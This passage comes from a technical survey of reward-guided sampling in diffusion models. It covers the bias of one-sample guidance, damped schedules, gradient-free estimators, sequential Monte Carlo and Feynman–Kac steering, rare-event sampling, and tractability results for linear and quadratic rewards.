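With a single completion, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the estimate is $\beta\nabla r(X^{(1)})$. For a smooth reward, this averages to $\beta\nabla\mathbb{E}[r(X_1)\mid X_t=x]$, which is steepest guidance, the best push if steering stopped right after it. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that smaller sampling steps average out the randomness of the completions but do not remove the bias.

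Expanding the logarithm shows what is missing:

$$\log h_t=\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r]+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\mathrm{Var}[r]+\dots,$$

where both moments are over the completions of the current state. Suppose one noisy state leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, while another always leads to 1. The expected reward is 1 for both, so one-sample guidance does not favour either. At $\beta=2$, however, $\log h_t$ is 3.3 for the uncertain state and 2 for the certain one, because later steering can still bring about the better outcome.

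### The bias in a Gaussian example

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the effect exactly for a Gaussian base distribution $\mathcal{N}(m,s^2)$ and the reward $r(x)=-(x-a)^2$, which peaks at $a$. Write $\kappa=\beta s^2$. The tilted distribution is also Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean } m+\frac{2\kappa}{1+2\kappa}(a-m),\qquad \text{variance }\frac{s^2}{1+2\kappa}.$$

One-sample guidance in a deterministic sampler instead gives

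$$\text{mean } m+\sqrt{\pi\kappa}\,e^{-\kappa}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt\kappa)\,(a-m),\qquad \text{variance } s^2e^{-2\kappa},$$

where $\mathrm{erfi}(z)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^ze^{y^2}dy$. Repeating the calculation for the memoryless stochastic sampler gives a mean shift of $(1-e^{-2\kappa})(a-m)$ and a variance of $s^2(1-e^{-4\kappa})/(4\kappa)$. The table lists how far the mean moves, as a fraction of the distance to the peak, and the variance as a fraction of the base variance.

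| $\beta s^2$ | Exact tilt: mean, variance | One-sample, deterministic | One-sample, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17, 0.833 | 0.19, 0.819 | 0.18, 0.824 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.333 | 1.08, 0.135 | 0.86, 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.86, 0.143 | 1.26, 0.002 | 1.00, 0.083 |

At $\beta s^2=1$, the deterministic sampler moves the mean past the peak and keeps only 13.5% of the base variance instead of the correct 33.3%. At $\beta s^2=3$, its variance is 58 times too small. The noise in the stochastic sampler reduces the error but does not remove it. DPS has the same bias here, because $r(\hat x)$ and the expected reward differ only by an amount that does not depend on the state. The reward and the base model are both correct in this example, so outputs can be over-optimised even without a flawed reward.

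The two guidance terms show where the error comes from. Given the current state, the finished sample has mean $\hat x$ and variance $\tau_t^2=s^2(1-t)^2/v_t$, with $v_t=t^2s^2+(1-t)^2$ as before. The exact term is

$$\nabla\log h_t(x)=-\frac{2\beta ts^2}{v_t}\cdot\frac{\hat x-a}{1+2\beta\tau_t^2},$$

and the one-sample term lacks the denominator $1+2\beta\tau_t^2$. It therefore pushes too hard while the outcome is uncertain and correctly at the very end.

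### Why more completions help so little

With $k$ completions, the guidance becomes a weighted average of the individual reward gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. In the Gaussian example, exact guidance needs the weighted average of the completions to lie

$$d=\frac{2\beta\tau_t\,|a-\hat x|}{1+2\beta\tau_t^2}$$

standard deviations from their ordinary mean. No weighting can take the average beyond the most extreme completion, and the expected maximum of $k$ standard Gaussian draws is at most $\sqrt{2\log k}$. Reaching $d$ therefore takes at least $e^{d^2/2}$ completions: 8 for a shift of two standard deviations, and about 3,000 for a shift of four.

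Dandapanthula and Boffi use this to show that going from one completion to $k$ moves the finished samples by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. A few completions can still help when the required shift is small, but no practical number can provide the correction for strong guidance toward a distant peak, where people would most want it.

### A flat penalty gives no direction

Strong guidance moves samples toward the peak of a smooth reward, but a hard safety verdict provides no gradient to guide them. Dandapanthula and Boffi model this case with a base distribution split evenly between clusters around $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The reward is $-R$ for negative outputs and zero otherwise.

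The tilted distribution puts probability $1/(1+e^{\beta R})$ on the bad side, which is 0.7% at $\beta R=5$. Plug-in guidance leaves half the probability there, however many completions it uses. The reward is constant on each side of zero, so its gradient is zero at every completion and the sampler runs without guidance.

Best-of-$n$ sampling needs no gradient. It returns a bad output only if all $n$ draws are bad, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$. In simulations with 1,000 groups of draws, the share of good outputs was 74.0% for $n=2$, 93.1% for $n=4$ and 99.6% for $n=8$. Matching the tilted distribution at $\beta R=5$ takes about seven draws.

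A safety classifier usually outputs a probability rather than a yes-or-no label, so the reward can be either that probability or its log. The choice matters because the probability is nearly flat in the unsafe region, and using the log avoids this. Near an image with a 1% predicted probability of being safe, the log is about 100 times as steep as the probability.

Guidance may fail to move samples between clusters even when the reward is smooth. From a state well inside one cluster, nearly all completions stay there, so a high reward elsewhere contributes almost nothing to the estimate. The exact $h$-function weights each cluster by its exponentiated reward, so an unlikely cluster can dominate if its reward is high enough. On a two-dimensional checkerboard with a smooth reward peaked near the centre, the exact tilt had a total variance of 0.46. Samples guided with one completion had a total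 variance of 1.93, and using eight completions reduced this only to 1.40. Too many samples stayed far from the reward's peak, which is the reverse of the error in the single-Gaussian example.

### Damping the reward

For a single cluster, the missing denominator suggests a simple repair. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace the constant strength $\beta$ with

$$\beta_t=\frac{\beta}{1+2\beta\tau_t^2},\qquad \tau_t^2=\frac{s^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2+t^2s^2}.$$

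With $\beta=s=1$, the guidance strength starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 halfway through and ends at 1. For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, this schedule makes one-sample guidance exact without extra computation. A smaller constant strength cannot make it exact. Setting $\beta s^2=0.55$ gives the deterministic sampler the correct variance of 0.333, but the mean still moves 0.77 of the way instead of 0.67.

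Real images have no single variance $s^2$, so $s^2$ has to be tuned. Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damped guidance on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When the reward was brightness inside a circle in the top right corner, ordinary guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue and left the fox orange.

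These comparisons rely on visual inspection of four images per condition, and they do not isolate the effect of the schedule. Most of the damped runs used $\beta=100$ and $s=0.1$. With those values, the formula gives a strength of 33 at the start and only 37 at $t=0.8$, so the guidance was weaker and nearly constant for most of the time range. The constant-strength comparisons used values from 30 to 100. The code also rescaled every plug-in gradient to unit length, which is not part of the theory.

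In a further test, the reward was a vision-language model's estimate of the probability that an image clearly showed a neon sign with the word "ECLIPSE". The table gives each method's average score over 20 generated images and the expected score of the best of several images.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 7–15 |
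| One completion | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 11–23 |
| Eight completions | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 37–76 |
| One completion, damped | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 11–23 |

Undamped guidance with one completion scored lower than no guidance. Drawing four unguided images and keeping the best took less time than making one guided image with eight completions, and scored higher. Keeping the best of 16 images left little difference in score between the methods.

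### Estimating without the reward's gradient

The failure on flat penalties comes from differentiating the reward, and there is another way to obtain the slope of the expected reward. Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, writes it as a covariance over completions:

$$\nabla\mathbb{E}[r(X_1)\mid X_t=x]=\frac{a_t}{c_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[X_1,\,r(X_1)\mid X_t=x\big].$$

This extends the earlier formula for a safe set to any reward: the push points toward completions with above-average rewards. Takakura and colleagues use the same idea in their practical estimator, which averages

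$$\frac{a_t}{c_t^2}\,r(X^{(i)})\big(X^{(i)}-\hat x\big)$$

over a few completions and multiplies the result by $\beta$. If the completions follow the correct distribution, this is an unbiased estimate of steepest guidance, and the reward can be any program that returns a number.

Takakura and colleagues tested steepest guidance on compressibility, a reward based on file size. On one prompt, a portrait of a golden-yellow lion, Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged a reward of $-14.35$ without guidance and $-5.25$ with steepest guidance from four completions. A finite-sample estimate of the h-transform, which also avoids reward gradients, reached only $-14.17$. They tuned the guidance strength separately for each method. The comparison shows that steepest guidance raises rewards effectively, but not that its outputs are closer to the tilted distribution.

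If safe outputs have a reward of 1 and unsafe outputs 0, the expected reward is the probability $h_t$ of ending up safe. Steepest guidance is then $\beta\nabla h_t$, while a hard constraint requires $\nabla h_t/h_t$. Jaiswal and Farooque's trained predictor lost much of its success rate because it also lacked the factor $1/h_t$. Dividing by an estimate of $h_t$ would restore this factor, but only if some completions are safe. From a state with a 1.7% chance of ending safe, eight completions are all unsafe 87% of the time, and the verdicts then give no information about which direction to steer.

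### Correcting the predicted samples

Other methods keep the reward's gradient and try to improve the samples at which they evaluate it. Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026), in *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, start from a bound on the value function. Leaving out an optional term that favours rare samples, it reads

$$\log h_t(x)\ge\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(X_1)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid X_t=x)\big)$$

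for any distribution $q$ of predicted samples. Ordinary training-free guidance raises the reward term and ignores the KL term. For a single predicted image, that KL divergence is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The method runs many samples together. At each step, it

1. predicts a finished sample from each noisy one with Tweedie's formula,
2. moves the predictions toward likely completions, using the diffusion model's score, while a repulsive force keeps them apart,
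3. adds noise to return them to the current noise level, and
4. applies reward guidance.

A correction that made $q$ match the true distribution of completions exactly would still not recover the optimal control. The KL term would be zero and the bound would become $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r]$, whose gradient is again steepest guidance. The bound equals $\log h_t$ only when $q$ is the *tilted* distribution of completions.

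The correction still matters in practice. Nguyen and colleagues steered a molecule generator toward new, drug-like molecules that should bind to a serotonin receptor. The unguided model succeeded 4.7% of the time. Guidance from uncorrected Tweedie predictions, combined with the push toward rare molecules, reduced this to 0.03%. The full method reached 22.7%, but a simpler correction with random noise and no interaction between samples reached 21.7%, so the interaction explains little of the gain. Increasing the number of samples from 512 to 3,000 gave no consistent improvement.

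On an image task with class labels, the correction raised accuracy from 48.2% to 54.0% but worsened the Fréchet inception distance from 89.5 to 105.4. It increased the running time by 36% on this task and by 85% for molecules.

### Looking one step ahead

Kim shows that DPS replaces the reward in the covariance formula with a linear approximation around $\hat x$. The error in DPS is therefore zero for linear rewards, and for smooth rewards it shrinks as the completions become more alike. If a network is instead trained to predict the expected reward from a noisy sample, its predictions near pure noise reflect the rewards of its training images more than those of the generator's own outputs.

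VaLoP evaluates such a network slightly later in sampling, where both errors are smaller. It takes one deterministic step to a state with 60% of the current noise level, computes the network's gradient there, and maps it back to the current state using the derivative of the step. The method would become DPS if the step went to zero noise, and ordinary guidance from the trained network if there were no step.

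Kim tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2, a learned model of human preferences, as the reward. GenEval, which the guidance did not target, checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes.

| Method | HPSv2 | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.286 | 0.694 | not reported |
| DPS | 0.361 | 0.711 | 54.5 |
| Trained network, no lookahead | 0.366 | 0.647 | 17.8 |
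| VaLoP | 0.382 | 0.726 | 30.4 |
| VaLoP with a learned shortcut | 0.387 | 0.702 | 15.4 |

The learned shortcut is a small network that replaces backpropagation through the generator. One network per generator works for all the rewards, but each reward still needs its own trained predictor, so VaLoP is only partly training-free. VaLoP estimates the gradient of the expected reward, not $\nabla\log h_t$, so a better estimate of that gradient does not reduce the bias from leaving out the variance term.

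### Optimising each step, or changing the start

The variational method of Pandey and colleagues solves the control problem one step at a time. At each step, an inner loop adjusts the control by gradient descent to balance the reward of the Tweedie prediction against a KL penalty for that step. Unlike full optimal control, the method assumes no steering at later steps and scores one average image instead of the range of possible ones. Pandey and colleagues justify these simplifications with empirical results, not a proof. When they used the method to restore ImageNet photographs from a nonlinear blur, the Fréchet inception distance was 34.3, compared with 78.1 for the best competing method. The inner loop multiplies the number of network evaluations per step.

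ReGuidance changes the starting noise. It takes a candidate image from any other method, runs the unguided deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise that would have produced it, and runs DPS forward from that noise. Local guidance is poor at moving samples between clusters, and a good starting point can partly make up for this.

Karan and colleagues tested ReGuidance on photographs with a large square missing. When applied to the output of DAPS, a strong restoration method, it lowered the perceptual distance to the original from 0.418 to 0.376. It also lowered CMMD, a measure of how unrealistic a set of images looks, from 1.10 to 0.63. When applied to the output of DPS itself, it raised CMMD from 0.72 to 1.11.

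ReGuidance depends on a deterministic sampler. With a stochastic one, the perceptual distance rose to 0.470, worse than without ReGuidance, because the added noise weakens the influence of the starting point. Optimal control toward the tilted distribution requires the opposite, a memoryless sampler. Karan and colleagues aim for one realistic image with a high reward, rather than samples from the tilted distribution. For certain Gaussian mixtures, they prove that ReGuidance improves a candidate's realism and reward.

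### When training-free guidance is optimal control

Guidance by the expected reward is exactly optimal when the remaining terms of $\log h_t$ are the same at every state. This holds at any guidance strength in the earlier linear Gaussian example, because the spread of rewards among completions is the same for every state. With the quadratic reward, the spread grows with distance from the peak, so the guidance is wrong even though everything else is Gaussian.

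The guidance is approximately optimal when $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the reward among completions is well below 1. Weak steering meets this condition throughout sampling, and stronger steering with a smooth reward meets it near the end, once the outcome is nearly settled. A developer can check the condition by simulating a few dozen completions from states at several noise levels. Approximate optimality also requires a memoryless sampler and completions drawn from the model's true conditional distribution, which a single Tweedie average does not represent.

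A strict safety constraint fails this test at any state from which the sample could still end up either safe or unsafe. Steering from such a state is greedy control, which chooses each push as if it were the last. Greedy control can still raise the reward, but it isn't guaranteed to be the least-cost control or to target the tilted distribution. Calling it optimal control is therefore justified only after checking the spread of rewards.

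## Reweighting and resampling many samples to correct guidance

Even when guidance is biased, reweighting the samples can still recover the tilted distribution. The sampler computes how much the guidance raised or lowered the probability of each sample's path, then weights the finished samples to compensate. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) makes this correction during sampling, on many samples at once, and shifts computation from unpromising samples to promising ones.

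### The algorithm

SMC runs $N$ samples, known as particles, side by side. Besides a control $u$, it needs a rough estimate $\hat V_t(x)$ of the value function $\log h_t(x)$. The estimate must equal 0 at the start and $\beta r$ at the end, but it can be any finite function in between. All particles start with weight 1. In each round, as *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) sets out, the algorithm

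1. moves every particle one step,
2. multiplies each particle's weight by a factor $g$, and
3. resamples, which means drawing $N$ new particles from the current ones with probability proportional to weight.

The new particles all receive the average of the old weights. Many implementations skip the third step until the weights have become too unequal.

With Euler–Maruyama steps, the factor is

$$\log g=\hat V_{t+\Delta}(X_{t+\Delta})-\hat V_t(X_t)-\sqrt{\Delta}\,u\cdot\xi-\tfrac12\|u\|^2\Delta,$$

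where $\xi$ is the noise drawn in that step. The change in $\hat V$ raises the weight of a particle whose prospects have improved. The last two terms are the log ratio between the base model's probability of the step and the steered sampler's, so they discount any improvement that the control made more likely. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that a guided sampler has already computed everything in this formula, so the weights need no extra network evaluations.

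To see why any guidance term will do, leave out resampling and multiply the factors along a whole path. The intermediate values of $\hat V$ cancel, and the total weight is

$$e^{\beta r(X_1)}\,\frac{d\mathbb{P}}{d\mathbb{P}^u}.$$

For any function of the output, the average of this weight times the function over steered paths equals the average of $e^{\beta r}$ times the function over *base* paths, so the result doesn't depend on the control. Dividing by the average weight gives the expectation under $p^*$. Resampling doesn't change this, because each particle's expected number of copies is proportional to its weight. The weighting also applies across particles with different starting noises, so it removes the initial value function bias.

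The result is exact only in the limit of many particles, because the algorithm divides by an average weight that is random. The algorithm also requires a stochastic sampler, and its target is the tilted version of the distribution the base sampler actually produces, including any errors.

### One resampling step

Suppose four half-finished pictures have equal weights of 1 and the sampler uses no guidance. At the last check, a safety classifier gave each picture a 25% chance of ending up safe. Now it gives them 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. Dividing the new chances by the old ones gives weights of 3.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2.

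The effective sample size measures how unequal these are:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{16}{10.48}\approx1.5.$$

The four weighted pictures are equivalent to about 1.5 equally weighted ones, which is their effective sample size (ESS). A common rule is to resample when the ESS falls below $N/2$, which is 2 here, so this population would be resampled. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives another version of the ESS, based on the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights, and this version comes to 2.0 here.

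One way to resample is to lay the weights end to end on a line of length 4, pick a random starting point between 0 and 1, and mark four points spaced 1 apart. If the first point is 0.5, three points land on the first picture's weight and one on the second's, so the first picture is kept as three copies, the second as one, and the other two are dropped. The three copies are identical at first, and fresh noise then separates them. If resampling happens late, little noise remains and the finished pictures look nearly the same.

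Without resampling, the weights tend to become more unequal until one particle holds almost all the weight, which is called weight degeneracy. The ESS can be high even when the result is badly wrong. If the safe outputs form two groups and no particle reaches the second, the particles in the first group may have equal weights and an ESS of $N$, even though half of the target is missing.

### How many particles

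For weighting without intermediate resampling, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the necessary number is roughly

$$N\approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{proposal})},$$

where the proposal is the distribution that the samples come from. The result holds when the log probability ratio varies little around its mean. It gives the scale rather than a working sample size. For a 10% average error, their bound asks for 10,000 times this number, whereas for a hard constraint with the base model as proposal, an elementary variance calculation shows that 100 times is enough.

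For steered paths under the memoryless schedule, the KL divergence is

$$K=\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\tfrac12\|u^*-u\|^2\,dt,$$

averaged over exactly steered paths. It is the same $K$ that limited the safety of a trained predictor. An error of 1 nat calls for about 3 particles per effective sample, and an error of 10 nats for about 22,000.

The formula for $g$ shows how good control achieves this saving. Over a short step, the random part of the change in $\hat V$ is $\sqrt\Delta\,\sigma\nabla\hat V\cdot\xi$. Choosing $u=\sigma\nabla\hat V$ cancels this term. If $\hat V$ is also the exact value function, the remainder vanishes by the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, so the weights never change and extra particles are not needed to correct the guidance.

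Weighting and guidance both help little when safe outputs are rare. With the unguided base model as proposal, weighting needs as many particles per safe output as rejection needs draws. On a prompt with a 1.7% safe rate, a thousand particles have an ESS of about 17, and a hundred particles contain no safe output 18% of the time. Guidance would reduce $K$, but estimating the guidance also requires safe completions, which are scarce.

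Intermediate resampling can help by splitting a rare outcome into stages. An outcome with probability 1 in 10,000 might consist of four stages, each survived by one particle in ten. A population of a few hundred particles could then reach the outcome, because resampling after each stage refills the population from the survivors. But this requires $\hat V$ to identify the survivors early, when even a good classifier has little information.

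### Feynman–Kac steering

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) applies SMC to image and text generators with ready-made reward models. Its method, Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, scores particles at intermediate steps with functions called potentials. The potentials along each path must multiply to $e^{\beta r}$, and one valid choice is the factors $e^{\hat V_{t+\Delta}-\hat V_t}$. The score typically comes from running the reward model on a predicted finished sample. In the paper's experiments, the particles mostly follow the unguided base sampler, so the reward needs no gradient and the method also works for text.

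A few particles can be enough for a visible effect. With three particles, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) followed prompts better than a fine-tuned version of SDXL (2.6 billion parameters) and used less computation. With eight particles, steering a text diffusion model *toward* toxicity, as a developer might do to find failures, raised the share of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7%. Keeping the best of eight independent texts could have raised it to at most 2.4%.

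The toxicity result depends on being able to judge half-finished text. In *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance*, Christie, Moss and colleagues (2026) show how such judgments can go wrong in masked diffusion models, which start from a fully masked sequence and reveal tokens gradually. To score a partial sequence with little compute, FK steering fills all remaining masks in one network evaluation, choosing each token independently. If the two missing words are "New York" or "San Francisco" with equal probability, half of the completions are "New Francisco" or "San York".

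Christie and colleagues built a test problem from artificial biological sequences in which they could compute every probability exactly, so network error could not affect the result. When they filled each masked token independently, many of the resulting sequences were impossible under the data distribution, and the proportion rose as more tokens were masked. If the reward gave no information about impossible sequences, FK steering with 16 particles did about as well as best-of-16, or worse. FK steering regained its advantage when the masks were filled jointly or when the reward still gave credit for useful fragments in impossible sequences. Joint filling, however, takes many network evaluations per score.

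They suspect that toxicity steering worked for the second reason, since a single swear word can reveal that a text is toxic even if the grammar is broken. A safety score that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence would probably give worse guidance. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) instead uses extra computation to choose the next state, by running a small SMC inside each particle.

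### Changing the drift to keep the weights even

Standard FK steering moves particles first and corrects them afterwards. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DriftLite*, adjust the movement so that less correction is necessary. Let $\pi_t\propto p_te^{\hat V_t}$ be the distribution that the weighted particles should follow at time $t$. Adding an extra drift $b$ to every particle would distort it, but changing each log weight at the additional rate

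$$\nabla\cdot b+b\cdot\nabla\log\pi_t$$

compensates exactly. This leaves $b$ free, and some choice of it makes the weights constant. Finding that choice means solving a differential equation in as many dimensions as the data, which is intractable. DriftLite therefore builds $b$ from at most three vector fields that the sampler mostly has to hand, such as the reward gradient and the score, and picks the mixture that minimises the variance of the weight changes. At each step this takes one linear system with up to three unknowns.

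On a 30-dimensional Gaussian mixture, this reduced the variance by several orders of magnitude. The gain was smaller on a realistic task, in which Ren and colleagues steered a model of proteins and the small molecules that bind to them toward physically valid structures. The valid share was 37.4% without steering, 37.9% with FK steering, 83.8% with gradient guidance plus SMC, and 85.6% with DriftLite. Gradient guidance plus SMC therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement, although DriftLite also cut bond-length violations from 42 to 24. DriftLite needs a reward with second derivatives, so it can't use a yes/no safety filter as the reward.

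Twisted SMC instead learns an approximation to the h-function, called a twisting function, and uses it to move the particles. Learning from weighted particles is unstable when a few of them hold most of the weight. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) limit how far each round of learning can go, measured in KL divergence. They do this by raising all weights to a power between 0 and 1 before fitting. In the four-picture example, a power of one half would increase the ESS from 1.5 to 2.7. The next round starts from the improved sampler, whose weights are already more even.

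The table compares the method with two alternatives, all given 48 sampler runs per text and 8 per image. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model (lower is better), and ImageReward is a learned model of human preferences. Perplexity and ImageReward were steering targets, but GenEval was not.

| Method | Perplexity | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one run | 104.4 | 0.233 | 0.428 |
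| Best-of-$n$ | 44.1 | 0.945 | 0.670 |
| FK steering | 36.7 | 0.930 | 0.630 |
| Trust-region twisted SMC | 29.8 | 0.979 | 0.601 |

The learned twist raised the targeted scores most, but its texts were less varied than those from FK steering, and its images matched their prompts less well than the best of eight independent images. FK steering did better than best-of-$n$ on text but worse on images. On this evidence, resampling with an unguided proposal does not reliably improve on choosing among finished images.

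### Avoiding repeated resampling

Resampling also has a drawback, because it leaves the particles with common ancestors. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which SMC with $N$ particles resamples at each of $n$ steps, and the error in the output distribution is proportional to $n/N$. Doubling the number of steps then requires twice as many particles for the same accuracy.

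An alternative method generates complete paths independently. At each step it tries two opposite noise draws and chooses between the resulting states with probability proportional to their estimated h-values. On average, this reproduces the guidance drift to leading order without any gradient. A final stage compares the current path, with weight $R$, to a new path, with weight $R'$, and switches to the new path with probability $\min(1,R'/R)$. The error falls faster than any power of the number of comparisons, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of steps. The proof assumes value estimates bounded away from zero, so it does not cover hard constraints.

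*ENCORE* (Yu, Syed and colleagues, 2026) keeps one sample at each of several noise levels and repeatedly exchanges samples at neighbouring levels. Each exchange extends the noisier sample by one guided move and cuts the cleaner one back to the noisier level. A random accept-or-reject rule keeps the target distribution exact. Every sample stores its full path, so cutting back requires no simulation, but memory grows with the square of the number of levels.

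Poor guidance increases rejections here but does not introduce bias. Let $\Lambda$ be the sum of the rejection rates over all levels. As the levels become finer, $\Lambda$ converges to a finite value if the guidance follows $\nabla\hat V$, but diverges without guidance. With about $2\Lambda$ levels or more, a fresh starting noise produces a finished sample roughly every $2+2\Lambda$ rounds. Each round advances half of the levels, so if the levels divide the sampler's steps evenly, a fresh sample takes about $1+\Lambda$ complete sampler runs.

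The benefit is mainly more varied outputs. On DMD2, a four-step image generator, ENCORE and FK steering reached comparable rewards. Among 32 outputs, the estimated number of effectively distinct images was 3.28 for ENCORE and 1.47 for FK steering. Nobody can sample the exact target distribution for such a model, so the experiment doesn't show which method came closer to it.

### Reaching rare outputs

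Subedi and colleagues designed their version of SMC for events the base model almost never produces. Because a yes/no outcome has no useful gradient, they replace it with a smooth function of how far a quantity lies from its threshold. They increase the guidance gradually as predictions of the finished sample become reliable. After resampling, they move duplicated particles apart with random steps that leave the target distribution unchanged.

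The tests covered a climate model's hot and dry extremes, using 1,024 particles and 200 steps. The speed-ups in the table compare the computation needed for equal accuracy, including the extra computation for guided steps. Dividing the computation plain sampling needs per hit by the speed-up gives the guided method's equivalent computation per hit, measured in unguided runs.

| Probability of event | Plain sampling: runs per hit | Speed-up | Steered: equivalent runs per hit |
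|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 318 | 9 | 35 |
| 0.021% | 4,720 | 47 | 100 |
| 0.0014% | 71,900 | 1,413 | 51 |

The computation required hardly depends on how rare the event is, which supports the argument that the quality of the control determines how many particles are needed. But these events concern regional averages of temperature and humidity, for which the look-ahead guidance has a convenient formula that it lacks for a neural safety classifier.

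The same run also gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, for any number of particles and any guidance. A developer could use this to measure how often a model produces a rare kind of unsafe output. Poor guidance would still make the estimate unreliable, since most runs could miss the event and a few could overestimate its probability.

### Steering the whole output distribution

Some goals concern the population of outputs rather than any single one, such as a balanced mix of men and women in pictures of doctors. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* replaces the average reward with a function $R(q)$ of the entire output distribution and maximises $R(q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The solution is again a tilt,

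$$q^*(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\Psi(x,q^*)},$$

where $\Psi(x,q)$ is the rate at which $R$ changes as $q$ puts more probability on $x$. The solution appears on both sides, because the value of one more picture of a man depends on how many there already are.

Suppose 80% of the base model's doctors are men, and let $R=-5(f-\tfrac12)^2$, where $f$ is the share of men. Then $\Psi=-10(f-\tfrac12)$ for a picture of a man and 0 for one of a woman, so $f$ must satisfy

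$$\frac{f}{1-f}=4\,e^{-10(f-1/2)}.$$

The solution is about 60%. A larger coefficient would bring it closer to half.

The algorithm estimates $q$ from the weighted particles, so each particle's push and weight depend on all the others. The weighted particles converge to $q^*$ as their number grows. In a one-dimensional test, they matched the target under three different noise schedules, while gradient steering without weights generally gave a different distribution. In a larger test, the base model generated an HIV protein in its closed form 79% of the time, although laboratory measurements suggest 25%. Stronger steering moved the outputs closer to the measured mix. The method needs a differentiable reward. Because it still resamples, a batch steered toward variety can contain near-copies.

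## Which rewards can be steered towards efficiently

If a model's outputs are bounded and the reward is continuous, the tilted distribution always exists, and under the memoryless schedule an optimal control produces it, but computing that control may take too long to be practical. If the base distribution is a stored list of samples, a program can compute the steered distribution exactly at every noise level, as *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) shows. But a trained model can represent far more outputs than any list could hold. For example, 100 features with two independent options each give about $10^{30}$ possible outputs.

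Steering is usually called efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the dimension $d$ and the required precision. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies samplers that can look up the exact score at any point and noise level. These samplers can steer efficiently towards linear rewards and towards quadratic rewards that curve upward in only a few directions, but not always towards quadratic rewards that curve downward in even a single direction.

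### Linear rewards

Let $\beta r(x)=v\cdot x$ for a fixed vector $v$. The total brightness of an image is a reward of this kind. Adding noise to the tilted distribution gives the density

$$p_t^*(x)\propto\int p(y)\,\exp\Big(v\cdot y-\frac{\|x-a_ty\|^2}{2c_t^2}\Big)dy.$$

Completing the square turns the exponent into

$$\frac{v\cdot x}{a_t}-\frac{1}{2c_t^2}\Big\|x+\frac{c_t^2}{a_t}v-a_ty\Big\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

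The integral is therefore the base model's own noisy density at a shifted point, times $e^{v\cdot x/a_t}$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$\nabla\log p_t^*(x)=\frac{v}{a_t}+s\Big(x+\frac{c_t^2}{a_t}v,\;t\Big).$$

This formula is exact and requires one ordinary network evaluation per step, with no backpropagation and no average over completions. Substituting it into Tweedie's identity shows that the steered model's predicted clean sample at $x$ is the base model's prediction at the shifted point. For the linear Gaussian example, the formula reproduces the guidance term $\beta ts^2/v_t$ found earlier.

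### Rewards that curve upward

Now let $\beta r(x)=\tfrac12\|Lx\|^2$, where the matrix $L$ has $k$ rows, so the reward depends on only $k$ directions. The formula for the average of an exponential under a Gaussian, read backwards, gives

$$e^{\frac12\|Lx\|^2}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I_k)}\big[e^{z\cdot Lx}\big].$$

Physicists call this the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform. For each fixed $z$, the right side contains a linear tilt with $v=L^\top z$, so the target is a mixture of linear tilts. A sampler can draw $z$ first and then run the linear method.

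Drawing $z$ is the difficult part, because its density is proportional to $e^{-\|z\|^2/2}Z(L^\top z)$, where $Z(v)=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{v\cdot X}]$. Estimating $Z(v)$ from base samples can take exponentially many draws, since rare outputs may dominate the average. Moitra and colleagues instead increase the tilt in small stages. Samples from one stage give the ratio of $Z$ between that stage and the next, and multiplying the ratios gives $Z(v)$. They repeat this on a grid of values of $z$, so the computation required is exponential in $k$ but polynomial in $d$.

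Alternating between drawing $z$ given $x$ and $x$ given $z$ would avoid the grid, but it can get stuck. If the base has two clusters on opposite sides of zero, a positive $z$ favours the positive cluster, which leads to another positive $z$.

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, extend the method from quadratics to any convex reward of the form $\beta r(x)=f(Ax)$, where $A$ has $k$ rows and the slope of $f$ never exceeds $\Lambda$. Their algorithm

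1. covers the possible values of $Ax$ with a grid of $m$ points and takes the tangent plane to $f$ at each,
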